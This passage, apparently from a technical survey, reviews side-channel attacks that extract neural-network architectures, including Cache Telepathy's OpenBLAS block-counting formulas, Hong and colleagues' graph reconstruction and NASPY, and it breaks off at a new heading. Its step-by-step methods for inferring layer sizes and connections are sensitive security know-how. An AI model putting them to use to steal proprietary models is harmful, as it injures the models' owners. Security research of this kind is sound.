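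Some operations leave no separate trace in the cache because software merges them with others. A library may compute a convolution, its bias and the following ReLU in a single routine, so the separate bias and ReLU functions never run. An attacker who monitors the combined routine can detect the ReLU only if its presence changes which code the routine executes. According to Deng and colleagues, high-performance libraries also fuse layers into specialised multiplication routines, which makes a layer's dimensions harder to infer from its memory accesses. Batch normalisation can leave no trace at all. During inference it multiplies and shifts each channel by fixed amounts, so a developer can build these amounts into the preceding convolution's weights and bias and delete the layer.

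The table shows what two stronger attackers could learn. One can monitor any code in the framework and its libraries, and the other sees the address of every memory access, to data as well as code. Neither makes errors.

| Missing from DeepRecon's trace | Visible in other code? | Visible in a full address trace? |
|---|---|---|
| Layer sizes | Yes, in the multiplication loops | Yes |
| Start of a branch | No | Yes, when the merge reads the saved output |
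| Presence of dropout | Only if the framework still calls it | Only if the framework still calls it |
| Dropout rate | No | No |
| Transposing and slicing | Yes, if they run as separate functions | Yes, if they run as separate functions |
| ReLU fused into a convolution | Only if it changes the code that runs | Only if it changes the memory accesses |
| Batch normalisation built into the weights | No | No |
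| Weights | Not from ordinary matrix multiplication | Not from ordinary matrix multiplication; partly from ReLU and max pooling |
| Inputs | Not from ordinary matrix multiplication | Partly, from ReLU, max pooling and embedding lookups |

Monitoring different code can also miss operations that DeepRecon detects. *Ownership Verification of DNN Architectures via Hardware Cache Side Channels* (Lou, Guo and colleagues, 2021) uses a cache attack to help owners prove theft. The owner builds a chosen pattern of operations into a network and later looks for it in the cache activity of a suspected copy. Lou and colleagues monitored the matrix library because DeepRecon detects convolutions but not their exact type or settings.

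In Lou and colleagues' traces, an ordinary convolution looks much like a fully connected layer because both are matrix multiplications. They told the two apart by position, since the fully connected layers come at the end of the networks they studied. Pooling involves no matrix multiplication, so it shows up only as a longer gap between multiplications, about one and a half times the usual gap. To tell max pooling from average pooling, they would need to monitor the framework's functions, as DeepRecon does. An attacker who wants both layer types and sizes therefore has good reason to monitor both the framework and the library.

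### Why weights and inputs are missing

Hong and colleagues also tested whether their attack could recover weights or inputs. They ran TensorFlow with different values of each and used GCOV, a tool that records which lines of source code run, to see whether the executed code changed. They found that TensorFlow's matrix multiplication runs the same code whatever numbers the matrices contain.

An attacker who monitors only this code therefore learns nothing about the numbers, even from an error-free trace. Hong and colleagues conjecture that this limit applies to cache attacks that monitor instructions in general, and that obtaining a network's weights is as hard as reading arbitrary parts of the victim's memory.

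A later attack, *CacheOut* (2020), fits the second half of the conjecture well. It exploited a flaw in Intel processors that leaked other programs' data, and used it on a network built with a small open-source library. It observed 98.4% of the weights in the leaked data and recovered their values with 95.2% accuracy. It succeeded because it read the weights directly instead of inferring them from which code ran.

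Multiplying matrices doesn't require any decisions based on the data, but a program can be written to make them. *Leaky Nets* (2021) studied networks on small embedded processors that skip multiplications by zero to save energy. By measuring the time this saves, an attacker can tell which input values are zero, which was enough to recover recognisable images of handwritten digits. The method doesn't work on general images, because it relies on most of the input being zero.

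Even in ordinary software, other layers often contain steps that run only for certain data values. Grover and colleagues found that in Torch, an older framework, convolutions, fully connected layers, batch normalisation, average pooling and softmax access memory in the same way for every input. ReLU, max pooling and the final step that picks the highest-scoring class write a value only if a comparison comes out a certain way, so their memory accesses depend on the input. The same is true of 15 of Torch's 18 activation functions (the simple functions, such as ReLU, that networks apply between layers).

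The numbers being compared depend on both the input and the weights, so these decisions can leak information about either. Grover and colleagues used the decisions in ReLU layers to predict the class of the input image.

Their attack does not refute the conjecture, though, because it needs more than a record of which code ran. In the compiled ReLU code that they print, the instructions for both outcomes of the comparison lie within a single 64-byte cache line, so a probe on that line would give the same result either way. However, one outcome reads a memory location that the other does not. An attacker would need to see data pages or addresses, not just instructions, to detect that read.

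Programs with different code layouts or measurable delays might still leak information through the instructions they run. In *On the Evaluation of User Privacy in Deep Neural Networks*, Shukla, Alam and colleagues (2022) traced one such leak to PyTorch's max pooling, whose running time varied with the image. An attacker without special privileges could predict an image's class by timing inferences. They tested five image networks on two kinds of Intel processor, and PyTorch's developers acknowledged the problem. A fix took two extra lines of code. This was a timing attack, not a cache attack, but it shows that a widely used framework did not run max pooling the same way for every input.

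Programs that compute sigmoid and tanh, two smooth activation functions, may behave differently depending on the input, because a processor has to approximate these functions and the approximation may handle large and small numbers differently. Grover and colleagues class both functions as input-independent because their formulas contain no comparisons. But *A Constant-Time Implementation Methodology for Activation Functions on Microcontrollers* (2026) reports that different ranges of inputs can produce characteristic execution patterns on these devices, and rewrites the functions to take the same time for every input.

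The GCOV test therefore supports only the conclusion that the matrix multiplication code TensorFlow ran in 2018 reveals neither weights nor inputs to someone who monitors instructions. But Grover and colleagues cite an estimate that convolutions make up more than 90% of the computation in many modern networks, so this conclusion still covers most of a network's work.

### When a graphics processor does the arithmetic

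Moving the arithmetic to a graphics processor (GPU) does not hide the call sequence, because the framework still runs on the main processor. When a network reaches a convolution, TensorFlow or PyTorch calls the same general function as it would without a GPU, and that function determines whether the work goes to a GPU. DeepRecon probes functions like these, above the hardware-specific code. Hong and colleagues (2020) explain that developers design frameworks this way so that one program can run on many kinds of hardware.

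The multiplication loops move to the GPU, so an attacker watching the main processor's cache can no longer count their repetitions. Hong and colleagues argue that the attacker could still estimate layer sizes from timings, as with ToyNet, using reference measurements from a similar GPU. They base this on how frameworks work and do not report a test on a GPU. This may be difficult in practice because the main processor usually sends work to the GPU and continues without waiting for the result. The time between two calls may then reflect how quickly the framework issues instructions rather than the layer's size.

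## Recovering layer sizes from matrix multiplication

The call sequence that DeepRecon observes is the same for a convolution with 3 filters as for one with 300. Cache Telepathy, the attack by Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas, recovers layer sizes by monitoring the matrix library that the framework calls, rather than the framework itself. By counting the blocks that the library processes, an attacker can estimate each matrix's dimensions and use them to calculate most of the layer's settings.

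### From a convolution to a matrix product

A convolution might have 64 filters, each 3 pixels wide and 3 high, and an input 56 pixels wide, 56 high and 64 channels deep. Every filter covers all 64 channels, so it has 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 weights. To compute one output number, the program lays a filter over a patch of the input, multiplies each weight by the input value beneath it, and adds up the 576 products. It does this for every filter at each of 56 × 56 = 3,136 positions.

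A single matrix multiplication can do all of this work. The program copies the 576 input numbers at each position into one row of matrix A, and the 576 weights of each filter into one column of matrix B. The product AB then has a row for each position and a column for each filter. (Storing each position's inputs as a column instead gives the same product with rows and columns swapped.) In GEMM notation, this layer has m = 3,136, k = 576 and n = 64.

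An attacker who has measured m, k and n for every layer can calculate the number and width of the filters in each. The number of filters is n. The value of k is the filter's area multiplied by the number of input channels, which equals the number of filters in the previous layer. The attacker therefore divides k by the previous layer's n and takes the square root to get the filter width. For the first layer, the number of input channels is public and is three for a colour image.

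Padding is a border of zeros that many networks add so that the output doesn't shrink. According to oneDNN's *Convolution*, the documentation of a widely used library of neural-network routines, a convolution that moves one pixel at a time has

output width = input width − filter width + padding + 1

where the padding counts both sides. (Yan and colleagues leave out the 1 in their version.) Without padding, the example's output would be 54 pixels wide and m would be 2,916, so an m of 3,136 implies one pixel of padding on each side.

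Pooling shrinks the width and height between layers. If m falls from 3,136 in one layer to 784 in the next, both have halved.

| Setting | How to calculate it | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Number of filters | n | 64 |
| Filter width | √(k ÷ previous layer's n) | √(576 ÷ 64) = 3 |
| Padding, both sides | output width − input width + filter width − 1 | 56 − 56 + 3 − 1 = 2 |
| Width of pooling or stride | √(m ÷ next layer's m) | √(3,136 ÷ 784) = 2 |

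These rules assume square filters. A 2 by 4 filter has the same area as a 1 by 8 filter, so an attacker who knows only the matrix dimensions cannot tell them apart. Yan and colleagues consider this a minor limitation because nearly all modern filters are square.

Fully connected layers are simpler, because the weight matrix already has one row per input and one column per output. A fully connected layer processes a whole batch in one multiplication, while a convolution needs one multiplication per input in the batch. Eight identical multiplications in a row therefore suggest a batch of eight. Identical neighbouring layers could produce the same pattern at one point in the network, but a batch of eight repeats the multiplication for every convolution.

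### Counting blocks

OpenBLAS, like most fast matrix libraries, uses a method called Goto's algorithm. It cuts A into blocks of P rows by Q columns and B into blocks of Q rows by R columns. Three nested loops work through the blocks. The outer loop covers the n columns of B in steps of R, the middle loop covers the shared dimension k in steps of Q, and the inner loop covers the m rows of A in steps of P. The numbers of iterations are

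iter₁ = ⌈n/R⌉, iter₂ = ⌈k/Q⌉, iter₃ = ⌈m/P⌉

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The block sizes are constants in OpenBLAS's public source code, so each count fixes a dimension to within one block.

In the 2018 preprint of their paper, Yan and colleagues explain why an attacker cannot get these counts by watching the instructions at the start of each loop. The starts of the outer and middle loops share a cache line, and the start of the inner loop is very close by, so a probe cannot tell the loops apart.

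Yan and colleagues instead watched the routines that the loops call. OpenBLAS has one routine that copies, or "packs", blocks of A into a buffer, another that does the same for B, and a kernel that multiplies the packed blocks. Each iteration of the middle loop goes as follows:

1. OpenBLAS packs the first block of A.
2. It packs the block of B in narrow strips and calls the kernel after each strip.
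3. It packs each remaining block of A and calls the kernel. The block of B is already in its buffer, so it needs no more packing.

The attacker therefore sees one call to the packing routine for A, a run of calls to the routine for B, and then more calls for A. The calls for A total iter₃. The number of calls for B, which Yan and colleagues name iter₄, gives the number of strips in the block of B. This pattern occurs iter₁ × iter₂ times in each multiplication.

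One published trace has one call for A, eleven for B and two more for A, so iter₃ = 3 and iter₄ = 11. If each strip has 24 columns, as it does for double-precision numbers on the test machine, eleven strips mean n is between 241 and 264.

The packing routines are loops too, and Yan and colleagues probed instructions inside them. These instructions run many times during a call, so each call produces a cluster of cache events, which is easier to distinguish from noise than a single event. The pattern from the two packing routines was so clear that Yan and colleagues did not need to watch the kernel.

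Counting gives only the number of blocks. To find how large the last ones are, the attacker uses timing. OpenBLAS does not finish with one small block but divides the last stretch equally between the final two iterations. If the time for an iteration is proportional to the size of its block, then

m = (iter₃ − 2)P + 2(t_small/t_normal)P

where t_normal is the time for a full block and t_small the time for one of the last two. The attacker avoids using the first iteration as the reference because it also packs B. The formula for k has the same form, with Q in place of P and times from the middle loop.

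For n, the strips make timing unnecessary:

n = (iter₁ − 2)R + 2 × iter₄ × s

where s is the width of a strip and iter₄ comes from the last two iterations of the outer loop. This formula applies when the outer loop runs at least twice. On the test machine R was 16,384, far more than the number of filters in any layer of VGG16 or ResNet50, so the outer loop ran only once per multiplication. In that case n is about iter₄ × s.

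### A worked example

The layer with 64 filters illustrates the formulas. This example uses the block sizes Yan and colleagues list for double-precision numbers: P = 512, Q = 256 and s = 24.

Dividing m = 3,136 by 512 gives 6.125, so the inner loop runs seven times. The first five iterations cover 512 rows each, or 2,560 in all. The remaining 576 rows make two blocks of 288. With perfect timing, t_small/t_normal = 288/512 = 0.5625, and the attacker calculates

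m = 5 × 512 + 2 × 0.5625 × 512 = 3,136.

Suppose the attacker overestimates the time for the small blocks by 5%. Their estimated size rises from 576 rows to about 605, and the estimate of m rises to about 3,165. The error in m is less than 1%, because the attacker counted the five full blocks exactly and used timing only to estimate the last two.

The attacker can remove the remaining error if the output is square, because m must then be a square number. The nearest squares are 55² = 3,025, 56² = 3,136 and 57² = 3,249, so an estimate of 3,165 rounds to 3,136. In this example, rounding gives the right answer as long as the timing error stays below about 9.6% in either direction.

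The attacker recovers the other two dimensions the same way. The middle loop runs three times, over 256, 160 and 160 columns, which gives k = 576. A 5% timing error would give 592, but dividing that by 64 channels gives 9.25, and the nearest square is still 9. For n, three strips of 24 columns give an estimate of 72. Yan and colleagues assume that the number of filters is a multiple of 64, so they would round this to 64.

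### What exact counts leave open

As with ToyNet, rough timings provide information that exact call counts do not. An attacker who counted every call correctly but had no timings would do worse than the one with a 5% timing error, because seven iterations of the inner loop show only that m is between 3,073 and 3,584. That range contains four square numbers, so the width could be 56, 57, 58 or 59.

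Rounding m to the nearest square number does not always correct the error either. For the last layer in one part of ResNet50, Yan and colleagues measured m as 3,072, while the true value is 3,136, or 56². The measurement is closer to 55², so rounding would give the wrong width. An attacker who knew that the network takes images 224 pixels wide, and expected each reduction to halve the width, would look for 112, 56 or 28 and choose 56.

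The method has a harder limit for small matrices. If m is between P and 2P, the inner loop runs twice, once for each of two equal blocks, and the attacker has no full block to compare them with. With P = 512, two iterations are consistent with any m from 513 to 1,024, which includes ten square outputs, from 23 to 32 pixels wide. If m is below P, there is only one iteration. The same limit applies to k but not to n, whose strips are so narrow that their number alone gives a good estimate.

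For one ResNet50 layer with 784 output positions, Yan and colleagues could only narrow m to between 524 and 1,536. The upper bound is twice 768 rather than twice 512, probably because the network used single-precision numbers, for which OpenBLAS chooses larger blocks.

They narrowed this range using the previous layer's measured m of 3,072. Pooling divides m by the square of the pooling width, which is a whole number, so the candidates were 3,072, 768, 341 and so on. Only 768 fell within the range. This gave the correct pooling width of 2, even though both values of m were slightly wrong. The paper gives the final value for this layer as 784 in one passage and 768 in another.

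An attacker can narrow a range for k in the same way. In another ResNet50 layer, the trace placed k between 68 and 384, and the previous layer's n was inferred to be 118. A filter one pixel wide gives a k of 118, while a filter two pixels wide gives 472, which is outside the range, so the filter must be one pixel wide. This argument assumes that the attacker knows which layer comes before. Yan and colleagues also had to consider a connection from a different earlier layer, which gave a second possible value of k, so uncertainty about the connections also made the layer's size uncertain.

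Some settings do not affect the matrix dimensions, or affect them in the same way as another setting. A convolution with a stride of 2 moves its filters two pixels at a time, which halves the width and height just as pooling does. The matrix dimensions are the same in both cases, so even an attacker with perfect measurements of m, k and n could not tell which one the network uses. The attacker could distinguish them by also probing for calls to pooling functions, as DeepRecon does.

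Activation functions such as ReLU also run outside the multiplication and don't affect its dimensions. Yan and colleagues suggest monitoring the standard math library, which programs generally use for sigmoid and tanh but not for ReLU. They add that nearly all convolutional layers use ReLU or a close variant, so even a guess would usually be right.

### Tests on VGG16 and ResNet50

Yan and colleagues tested the attack on a Dell workstation with a four-core Intel Xeon E3 processor and an 8 MB last-level cache (LLC). The victim ran VGG16 and ResNet50 using the machine-learning frameworks Keras and Theano. The attacker's program ran on a different core under the same operating system. The victim used a single thread, which made the traces easier to read because packing calls from several threads sharing a multiplication could have overlapped.

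Cache Telepathy tested both Flush+Reload and Prime+Probe against OpenBLAS and Intel's MKL. MKL is closed source, but the paper found its block sizes by enlarging a test matrix until the number of iterations rose by one. For large matrices, MKL's function calls follow the same pattern as OpenBLAS's.

With Flush+Reload on OpenBLAS, the error in n was negligible for every layer. The attack also measured m and k accurately for VGG16 and for the first part of ResNet50. In the middle parts of ResNet50, it mostly found only ranges for m and k, because the matrices there are often smaller than two blocks.

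Yan and colleagues measured success by the number of candidate designs remaining. They assumed that an attacker already knows the number and types of layers, that each convolution has between 64 and 2,048 filters in steps of 64, and that filters are between 1 and 11 pixels wide. This gives 32 × 11 = 352 possibilities per convolution. They counted only the five distinct convolutions in VGG16 because the others repeat them, so the search begins with 352⁵, or about 5.4 × 10¹², candidates.

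ResNet50 has four distinct modules of three or four layers. The layers within a module can connect in different ways, which raises the initial number of candidates to more than 6 × 10⁴⁶.

| Attack | VGG16 candidates left | ResNet50 candidates left |
|---|---|---|
| Flush+Reload on OpenBLAS | 16 | 512 |
| Prime+Probe on OpenBLAS | 16 | 512 |
| Flush+Reload on MKL | 64 | 6,144 |
| Prime+Probe on MKL | 1,936 | 5.7 × 10¹⁵ |

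If all candidates are equally likely, the attack on OpenBLAS reduces the uncertainty about VGG16 from roughly 42 bits to 4, and about ResNet50 from roughly 155 bits to 9. The 16 remaining candidates for VGG16 are probably the 2⁴ ways of choosing between pooling and stride at the four points where the image shrinks between the five convolutions. If so, a probe for max pooling could have removed all but one of them, while better measurements of the matrices would have removed none.

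MKL is harder to attack because it handles small matrices with a single loop over the largest dimension and no packing. An attacker can count the iterations to estimate that dimension, but the time per iteration gives only the product of the other two. Prime+Probe was too noisy to extract anything useful from this loop, which explains the very large number in the table. Without the last module of ResNet50, where the matrices are small, the number falls to 41,472.

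The 2018 preprint ends with the same 16 candidates for VGG16 but starts from a much larger figure, more than 10³⁵, because it counts all 13 convolutions and all three fully connected layers. This difference in counting does not mean that the attack had become weaker by 2020. The starting figures leave out the choice between pooling and stride, which the final figures include, so comparing the two understates the reduction in this respect.

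Yan and colleagues also estimated the cost of training every remaining candidate and comparing the results. At two days of GPU time per network and $3 an hour, 16 candidates cost about $2,000, 512 about $74,000, and 6,144 over $884,000. An attacker may not need to train them all, since the candidates are the same as the real network or very close to it.

The choice of networks probably favoured the attack. VGG16 and ResNet50 are published designs, and apart from ResNet50's first layer, their filters are all 1 or 3 pixels wide. Their filter counts are all multiples of 64, as the attack assumes, so rounding the measured 118 to a multiple of 64 gave the correct 128. An attacker who relied on this assumption would get the wrong number for a layer with 100 or 120 filters. Without the assumption, even an exact count of strips leaves up to 24 possible values of n.

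### Libraries and processors since 2020

OpenBLAS still works in much the same way. The *Developer manual* distributed with version 0.3.31 describes the library's matrix multiplication as based on Goto's algorithm and lists the cache block sizes among the parameters to tune for a new processor. Version 0.3.18 added separate kernels for small matrices on some Intel processors, but OpenBLAS uses them only when m × n × k is at most one million. For the smallest convolution in ResNet50, with m = 3,136 and k = n = 64, this product is about 12.8 million, so the change should not affect the attack on that network.

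A more important change is that many programs no longer turn convolutions into matrix multiplications. In *What's new in TensorFlow 2.9*, Gadde and Yarrington (2022) announced that TensorFlow would use oneDNN by default on Linux for Intel's Cascade Lake and newer processors. For most layer shapes, oneDNN computes the convolution directly, without building a matrix of patches. It uses matrix multiplication only as a fallback, for example when a filter is more than 14 pixels wide or the padding exceeds half the filter's width. The filters in VGG16 and ResNet50 are well within these limits.

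With direct convolution, the attacker has no packing calls to count, and the formulas for m, k and n no longer apply. The program still repeats its work for every position, channel and filter, so its memory accesses still depend on the layer's size, but an attacker would have to study the new routines and derive new formulas. oneDNN can also fuse the addition of a shortcut's output into the convolution, which removes the separate step that Yan and colleagues timed to find shortcuts. Models compiled into stand-alone programs may not call a shared matrix library.

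Deng and colleagues showed in 2026 that software can reveal layer sizes even if it doesn't use Goto's algorithm. They attacked two proof-generating systems that write the model's calculations into a large table. A layer's filter width, number of filters and stride determine how many entries each system writes and in what order. Deng and colleagues found these relationships by studying one system's source code. They then trained a program on labelled traces and used the relationships to rule out impossible combinations of settings.

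The attack correctly identified 98.6% of layer types and 93.2% of layer settings from single Prime+Probe traces of VGG16 and ResNet-18. Much like the attack by Yan and colleagues, it takes a noisy measurement and then applies exact rules about which sizes fit together, but its rules are specific to the proof software.

Public clouds have also become less favourable to Cache Telepathy. Yan and colleagues first wrote that cloud providers widely merge identical memory pages, but by 2020 they wrote that most providers disable this. Without shared pages, an attacker has to use Prime+Probe, which did as well as Flush+Reload against OpenBLAS but much worse against MKL.

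The Xeon E3 in the test also has an inclusive LLC, which later Intel server chips lack. Yan, Sprabery and colleagues (2019) noted in *Attack Directories, Not Caches* that researchers had demonstrated Prime+Probe-style attacks only on inclusive caches, so they attacked the directory that tracks the lines in private caches. Yan's doctoral thesis, *Cache-Based Side Channels* (2019), which also covers Cache Telepathy, concludes that the directory exposes every kind of cache hierarchy to such attacks, inclusive or not.

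Zhao and colleagues later exploited the same kind of directory in Google's cloud, where they recovered a median of 81% of the bits of a temporary secret number used in a digital signature. Older methods of preparing the attack took 10 to 24 times as long there as on a quiet machine, so the researchers had to develop faster ones. They did not try to measure matrix multiplications, which would require timing individual blocks as well as detecting whether a routine ran. In the worked example, a 10% timing error is enough to give the wrong width.

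## What an exact trace leaves ambiguous: connections between layers

An attacker who knows the type and size of every layer still needs to know which layers feed which. In VGG16 each layer feeds the next, so the connections follow from the order of the trace, but that order is not enough for a network with shortcuts. Deng and colleagues note that one sequence of ResNet operations can fit different shortcuts, so they treat the connections as a separate recovery goal.

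The call sequence shows where two branches meet, usually at an addition, but not where they parted.

### Ten graphs for one trace

The 2020 attack by Hong and colleagues first generates every graph that could have produced the trace, working backwards from the last operation. A convolution or a ReLU takes one input, so the algorithm connects it to the preceding operation. An addition or a multiplication takes two inputs, so the algorithm divides the earlier operations between two branches in every possible way, repeats the procedure on each branch, and combines the results.

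The trace of ToyNet, a small demonstration network from Hong and colleagues, has five operations followed by an addition. They report ten candidate graphs but do not list them. One way to get ten is to assume that both branches start from the same point and that the program finishes one branch before it begins the other. The five operations then fall into three consecutive groups: those before the split, those on the first branch and those on the second. The first branch can be empty because a shortcut may carry its data unchanged. The first row of the table shows the real ToyNet.

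| Before the split | First branch | Second branch |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1, normalisation 1 | – | Convolution 2, normalisation 2, ReLU |
| Convolution 1, normalisation 1 | Convolution 2 | Normalisation 2, ReLU |
| Convolution 1, normalisation 1 | Convolution 2, normalisation 2 | ReLU |
| Convolution 1 | – | Normalisation 1, convolution 2, normalisation 2, ReLU |
| Convolution 1 | Normalisation 1 | Convolution 2, normalisation 2, ReLU |
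| Convolution 1 | Normalisation 1, convolution 2 | Normalisation 2, ReLU |
| Convolution 1 | Normalisation 1, convolution 2, normalisation 2 | ReLU |
| Convolution 1, normalisation 1, convolution 2 | – | Normalisation 2, ReLU |
| Convolution 1, normalisation 1, convolution 2 | Normalisation 2 | ReLU |
| Convolution 1, normalisation 1, convolution 2, normalisation 2 | – | ReLU |

All ten call the same functions in the same order. If they are equally likely, an attacker with an error-free call sequence still needs log₂ 10 (about 3.3) bits of information to identify the right one.

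With n operations before the point where the branches meet, this way of counting gives n(n − 1)/2 graphs.

### Discarding graphs that do not fit

In the second step, the attacker works forward from the network's input and estimates the size of each layer's output from the timings and the number of matrix operations in the trace. An addition needs two inputs of the same dimensions, so the attacker drops any graph in which the dimensions do not match.

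This works well when layers change the size of the data, but in ToyNet only the first convolution does, turning 3 channels into 10. Every later operation returns 10 channels of the same width and height, so the two inputs to the addition match in all ten graphs, and each operation does the same amount of work in all of them. Even exact sizes and timings would leave ten candidates. Hong and colleagues do not say how many remain for ToyNet after this step.

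An attacker who knows how people build networks could still pick out the right graph. Normalisation usually comes straight after a convolution and is the only layer that uses the convolution's raw output. Only three of the ten graphs fit this pattern. One is ToyNet, the second has a shortcut that skips only a ReLU, and the third runs a lone ReLU alongside a convolution. Few designers would build the second or third.

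The timings also need more interpretation than Hong and colleagues suggest when they say that computation time is proportional to the number of multiplications. By the settings in their text, ToyNet's first convolution needs 27 times as many multiplications as its second, yet the second took nearly twice as long. The second is a depthwise convolution, which PyTorch ran as ten small matrix multiplications, one per channel, and the overhead of ten separate calls probably outweighed the arithmetic. The attacker therefore has to know what kind of convolution a layer is to learn much from its timing. PyTorch calls the same function for both kinds, so the attacker can tell them apart by the number of matrix multiplications but not by the call sequence alone.

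Those counts do not determine all of ToyNet's settings. The PyTorch trace fits a filter width of either 3 or 5 in the first convolution. The TensorFlow trace fits the same two widths and any number of output channels up to 24.

### MalConv and ProxylessNAS-CPU

Hong and colleagues tested the full attack on two networks. MalConv detects malware by reading the raw bytes of a program file, up to two million of them. It slices the data in two, runs a convolution on each part and multiplies the results together. The algorithm generated 20 candidate graphs. (The formula above gives 21 for the seven operations before the multiplication, so the algorithm must count slightly differently.)

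To eliminate candidate graphs, Hong and colleagues timed convolutions over a grid of eight channel counts, ten filter widths and nine strides, and did the same for fully connected layers over their own grid of settings. They then checked which graphs could turn an input of 8 by 2,000,000 numbers into a single output, using settings that fit the timings. Some operations change dimensions in a fixed way. For example, a sigmoid leaves them unchanged and a transpose swaps two of them. Hong and colleagues had to try every possible slice for slicing operations, and for pooling they assumed that the window matched the stride of the preceding convolution. Only one graph, with one set of settings, met these constraints, and it was correct.

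Timings can help an attacker rule out some incorrect graphs. One such graph puts both convolutions on the same path and multiplies the result by its own sigmoid. The attacker could not reject it as unconventional, because x × sigmoid(x) is a common activation function. But in this graph, the second convolution processes the output of the first instead of the original data. If the first convolution shortened the data, the second would finish much sooner than it does in the real network.

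ProxylessNAS-CPU is an image classifier designed by neural architecture search, in which a program tries many designs automatically. It has too many operations and shortcuts for the attacker to generate every graph. But such searches usually build a network from repeated blocks, so Hong and colleagues looked for the blocks first. They slid windows of one to nine operations along the trace and counted how often each sequence occurred. For each length, they kept the most frequent sequence that followed the rules of the search. Normalisation had to follow a convolution, a block with a depthwise convolution had to end with an ordinary convolution and normalisation, and an addition could not come in the middle of a block. The longest sequence they kept had nine operations, ended in an addition and occurred eight times.

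Combining the blocks gave 180,224 candidate graphs. More rules then fixed the sizes. A depthwise convolution returns as many channels as it receives, and the attacker can roughly estimate that number by counting matrix multiplications. In one layer the attacker counted 143. Channel counts are usually even, so the candidates were 142 and 144, and the final estimate was 144. The convolution after a depthwise one always has a filter width and stride of 1. For another layer, the attacker had to profile only 60 combinations of settings. Again one candidate remained, and it matched the victim exactly.

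The reconstruction took 12 CPU hours. Hong and colleagues compare this with 40,000 GPU hours for an architecture search from scratch, but that figure is for NASNet, a different network. The search that produced ProxylessNAS reportedly took 200 GPU hours, not counting the work behind the network it started from.

### What the zero error rests on

Hong and colleagues report zero error in both the settings and the connections for both victims. They measure error in the connections by the number of edits needed to turn the reconstructed graph into the true one. These two successes show that exact reconstruction is possible, but they are little evidence of how often it would work on other networks.

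Much of the result for ProxylessNAS-CPU comes from the attacker's prior knowledge of the search space, the set of designs that the search could have produced. Hong and colleagues describe it as having five blocks of about three layers each, with 432 options per block, which makes 432⁵, or about 10¹³, designs. If each layer could differ from the others in its block, there would be 432¹⁵, or about 10³⁹. With all designs equally likely, knowing that layers repeat within a block reduces the attacker's uncertainty by 87 bits, from 131 to 44, before the attacker records any trace.

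The rules about blocks also determine where shortcuts begin. In each of the eight nine-operation blocks that end in an addition, eight operations come before the addition. The formula therefore gives 28 graphs per block and 28⁸, or about 380 billion, for all eight, even assuming that every shortcut stays within its block. Comparing data sizes would eliminate most of these graphs, because such blocks expand the data to many more channels and then shrink it again, so few points inside a block match its output in size.

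Sizes help less with shortcuts that leave the block. Neighbouring blocks often produce outputs of the same dimensions, as the three blocks in the first part of ResNet50 do. A shortcut could start one or two blocks back without changing the calls, the sizes or the amount of arithmetic. An attacker chooses one block back because that is how people build ResNets.

The attack also depends on the network using conventional sizes, because an attacker can only find settings that are in the grid. The grid for MalConv's convolutions must have included MalConv's own settings, since the reconstruction was exact, but it had no entry for 64 channels, a very common number. The attacker needs timing profiles from similar hardware running the same software. Finally, the algorithm assumes that every operation in the trace contributes to the network's output, and some of the defences that Hong and colleagues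 propose would make that assumption false.

Lou, Guo and colleagues (2022) object in *NASPY* that users may run customised libraries, so an attacker cannot count on having the same version. They add that accurate size estimates are hard to get outside the laboratory and that ProxylessNAS-CPU is too small and simple to represent modern architecture search. The objection about versions applies less to cloud services that supply a standard framework, the setting Hong and colleagues had in mind.

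### Finding connections from data addresses

Lou and colleagues monitored the matrix library instead of the framework, and trained a neural network to translate the cache events into a sequence of layers. The network got 3.2% of the operations wrong. They concluded that they could not determine the exact connections between layers even from a correct sequence.

The attacked networks consist of cells, each with four nodes. Each node applies a separate operation to each of two earlier results, then combines the outputs. The first node has two results to choose from, the second has three, the third four and the fourth five. If a node's two inputs must differ, there are 2 × 6 × 12 × 20 = 2,880 ways to connect a known sequence of eight different operations, or about 11.5 bits of uncertainty per cell design.

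To resolve this, Lou and colleagues assumed an attacker with physical access who records the addresses that pass between processor and memory. If one layer reads from an address that another wrote to, the two are connected. They recovered every connection in six networks this way, without seeing any of the data.

*Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (2019) explains why the method works so well. During inference, a program reads the weights and the input image without changing them, so the only data it writes and then reads back are the results passed between layers. The attacker sees these reads only if they miss the cache and go out to memory. On the graphics processor tested, more than 98% of reads in additions missed the cache, because other data had pushed the saved result out by the time the program reached the end of a branch. The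 researchers measured this with a profiling tool instead of a physical probe.

A perfect attacker who receives every data address would not depend on cache misses. Because programs often reuse memory, this attacker would have to match each read with the most recent write to the same address. An exact trace makes this possible because it records the order of events.

An attacker who wants an accurate network of this kind, but not an exact copy, can guess the connections as long as the operations are right. Lou and colleagues kept one network's operations and settings but connected the operations at random, five times. On CIFAR-10, a standard image classification test with ten categories, the original network scored 96.82% and the random versions scored between 96.44% and 96.77%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, the original scored 81.07% and the random versions between 80.16%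 and 80.95%. When the operations were random as well, average accuracy fell to 91.85% on CIFAR-10 and 72.49% on CIFAR-100.

### Prior knowledge and unusual designs

When several graphs produce the same trace, the trace gives no reason to prefer one of them. Write P(g) for the probability that the attacker gave graph g beforehand. After an exact observation o, the probability of any graph that fits is

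P(g | o) = P(g) / Σ P(g′),

where the sum covers all the graphs that would produce o. The observation removes the graphs that do not fit and leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged. If ToyNet's ten graphs were equally common in practice, the attacker would guess correctly 10% of the time. If the real design were 81 times as common as each of the others, the figure would be 81/90, or 90%.

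Prior knowledge also helps with identifying layers. In the 2019 work on graphics processors, an attacker who looked separately at each of the small programs that make up a layer misidentified about 30% of them. The attack used a method from speech recognition, which combines the sound of a word with the likelihood of that word coming next. Some sequences of layers are likewise more likely than others. A fully connected layer rarely comes directly after a convolution, for example, and a ReLU often comes after normalisation.

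Almost every attack relies on some knowledge of this kind. Lou and colleagues say their attacker knows only that an architecture search produced the network, but they also set the padding to half the filter width because designers normally do, and they guess that pooling windows are 3 or 5 wide because the trace barely changes with window size.

Knowing the search space does not always narrow down the candidates enough. Even the deliberately compact search space in *NAS-Bench-101* (Ying, Klein and colleagues, 2019) contains 423,000 different architectures, so specifying one takes 18.7 bits.

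Conventions can also be wrong for a particular victim. *Exploring Randomly Wired Neural Networks for Image Recognition* reports that several kinds of randomly connected network reach competitive accuracy on ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark, so a good network need not follow the usual patterns. An attacker who assumes that shortcuts span one block may reconstruct such a network as a more conventional design that fits every call, size and timing. Recording more traces would not expose the mistake, because both designs would produce the same observations.

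## Attacks without shared code: compiled models and graphics processors

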